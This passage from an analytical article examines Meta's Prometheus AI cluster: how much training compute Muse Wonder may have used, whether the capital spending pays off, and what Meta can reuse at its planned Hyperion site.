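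Meta's own figures suggest that better training methods mattered more than new hardware at first. VibeCodeHQ reports that Spark's new pre-training methods need about a tenth of the computing that Llama 4 Maverick did. Epoch AI estimated in August that Prometheus has about four times the computing capacity of the cluster used for Llama 4. If both figures are right, the two gains multiply. Meta trained Llama 4 on as many as 100,000 GPUs and developers were still disappointed, which is a reason not to rely on hardware alone.

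Rivals' results show that nobody needs this particular cluster. Anthropic, for example, is the main user of a site in Indiana that runs on Amazon's chips instead of NVIDIA's, though it isn't clear where it trained Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic and OpenAI also use some of the largest data centers in the world, so their success doesn't show that big clusters are unnecessary. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of that. It scores two points more than Muse Wonder, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is not a main user of any of the five largest sites, though Moonshot could be renting a lot of computing elsewhere.

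Test scores also depend on how much computing a model uses when it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference within one trained model is larger than the gap between Opus and Muse Wonder.

To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know at least how much computing Meta used to train Muse Wonder. Meta credits the larger base models but doesn't say how much larger they are or how much computing they took. Epoch AI's estimates give only a rough ceiling. If the whole site had worked on Muse Wonder from January 18, 2026 until the launch, and a third of its peak 16-bit speed had gone into training that Meta kept, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s, at 400 trillion operations a second each, come to about 3 × 10²⁵. Muse Wonder could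 therefore have had up to 100 times as much computing as Llama 3. The true figure is probably far lower, because Meta was developing other models at the same time and must have finished training some time before the launch.

Prometheus probably works well enough to train a competitive model, and it probably let Meta train a larger one sooner than it otherwise could have. Only Meta could estimate how much worse Muse Wonder would have been with half the GPUs.

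### Is it a good investment?

Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Meta had committed "like $100 billion, $200 billion" at the end of 2025, before anyone had seen the new models. His figure was rough and covers far more than Prometheus. According to Witman, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

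Optimistic investors can point to a business growing fast enough to pay for many mistakes. Revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter, to $64.6 billion, and the shares gained more than 5% after the results. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in the announcement. The Muse app, launched on September 8, had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

The growth is weak evidence that Prometheus is paying off, though. It came from advertising, where Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each, according to *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (정, 2026). AI may well have helped Meta choose those ads, but Muse Wonder can't have, because it came out after the quarter ended.

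If its equipment lasts five years, Prometheus alone costs $3.6 billion a year, about 1.4% of Meta's revenue at the current rate. Meta would recover that with a small improvement in advertising, before counting the other costs of earning that money. The whole program is much harder to justify. Spreading $140 billion over five years gives $28 billion a year, or 11% of revenue, and that covers only what Meta buys in 2026.

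Gerut quotes Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, who says investors still want clarity on how the spending will turn into returns. They may also have to supply more of the money. Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June (Meta, 2026). According to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026), it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. If it issues shares to do so, each existing share will represent a smaller part of the company. A New Mexico court has also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, more than Prometheus has cost so far, over an old privacy scandal, though Meta plans to appeal.

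Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, warns that if agents that shop for people succeed, they could disrupt the advertising that pays for Meta's AI spending. Wang says his own agent finds and buys obscure teas every week. People whose agents search for them have less reason to look at ads, so Meta would have to earn money from purchases or subscriptions instead.

If Meta ends up with more computing than it needs, renting some of it out would limit the loss. Colossus 2 is a precedent, as Anthropic uses it alongside its owner, SpaceXAI. But rents would probably be lowest when many companies had spare capacity, which is also when Meta would most need the income. Because the tents lack backup generators, they would be more suitable for customers training models than for customers running online services.

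### What can Meta reuse at Hyperion?

Hyperion, Meta's next giant cluster, is in Louisiana and could grow to 5 gigawatts. Prometheus's software should be the easiest part to reuse there, because Meta's methods for surviving failures and setting power limits already work on other chips. The two sites could in principle share some work over Meta's long-distance network.

Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 1,632 megawatts in 2028, enough to run about 740,000 GPUs at 2.2 kilowatts each. At the reliability Meta has reached since the Muse Wonder runs, a job using all of them would be interrupted every four and a half minutes.

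The buildings are harder to copy because much of Prometheus came from halls that Meta already owned or could rent nearby. A site without them would need far more new construction. At Epoch AI's price per megawatt for Prometheus, the 2028 version of Hyperion would cost about $62 billion. The full Hyperion site would cost about $145 billion if its planned 5 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads, or about $190 billion if it refers to IT power alone. Even $145 billion equals the most that Meta expects to spend on all its capital projects in 2026.
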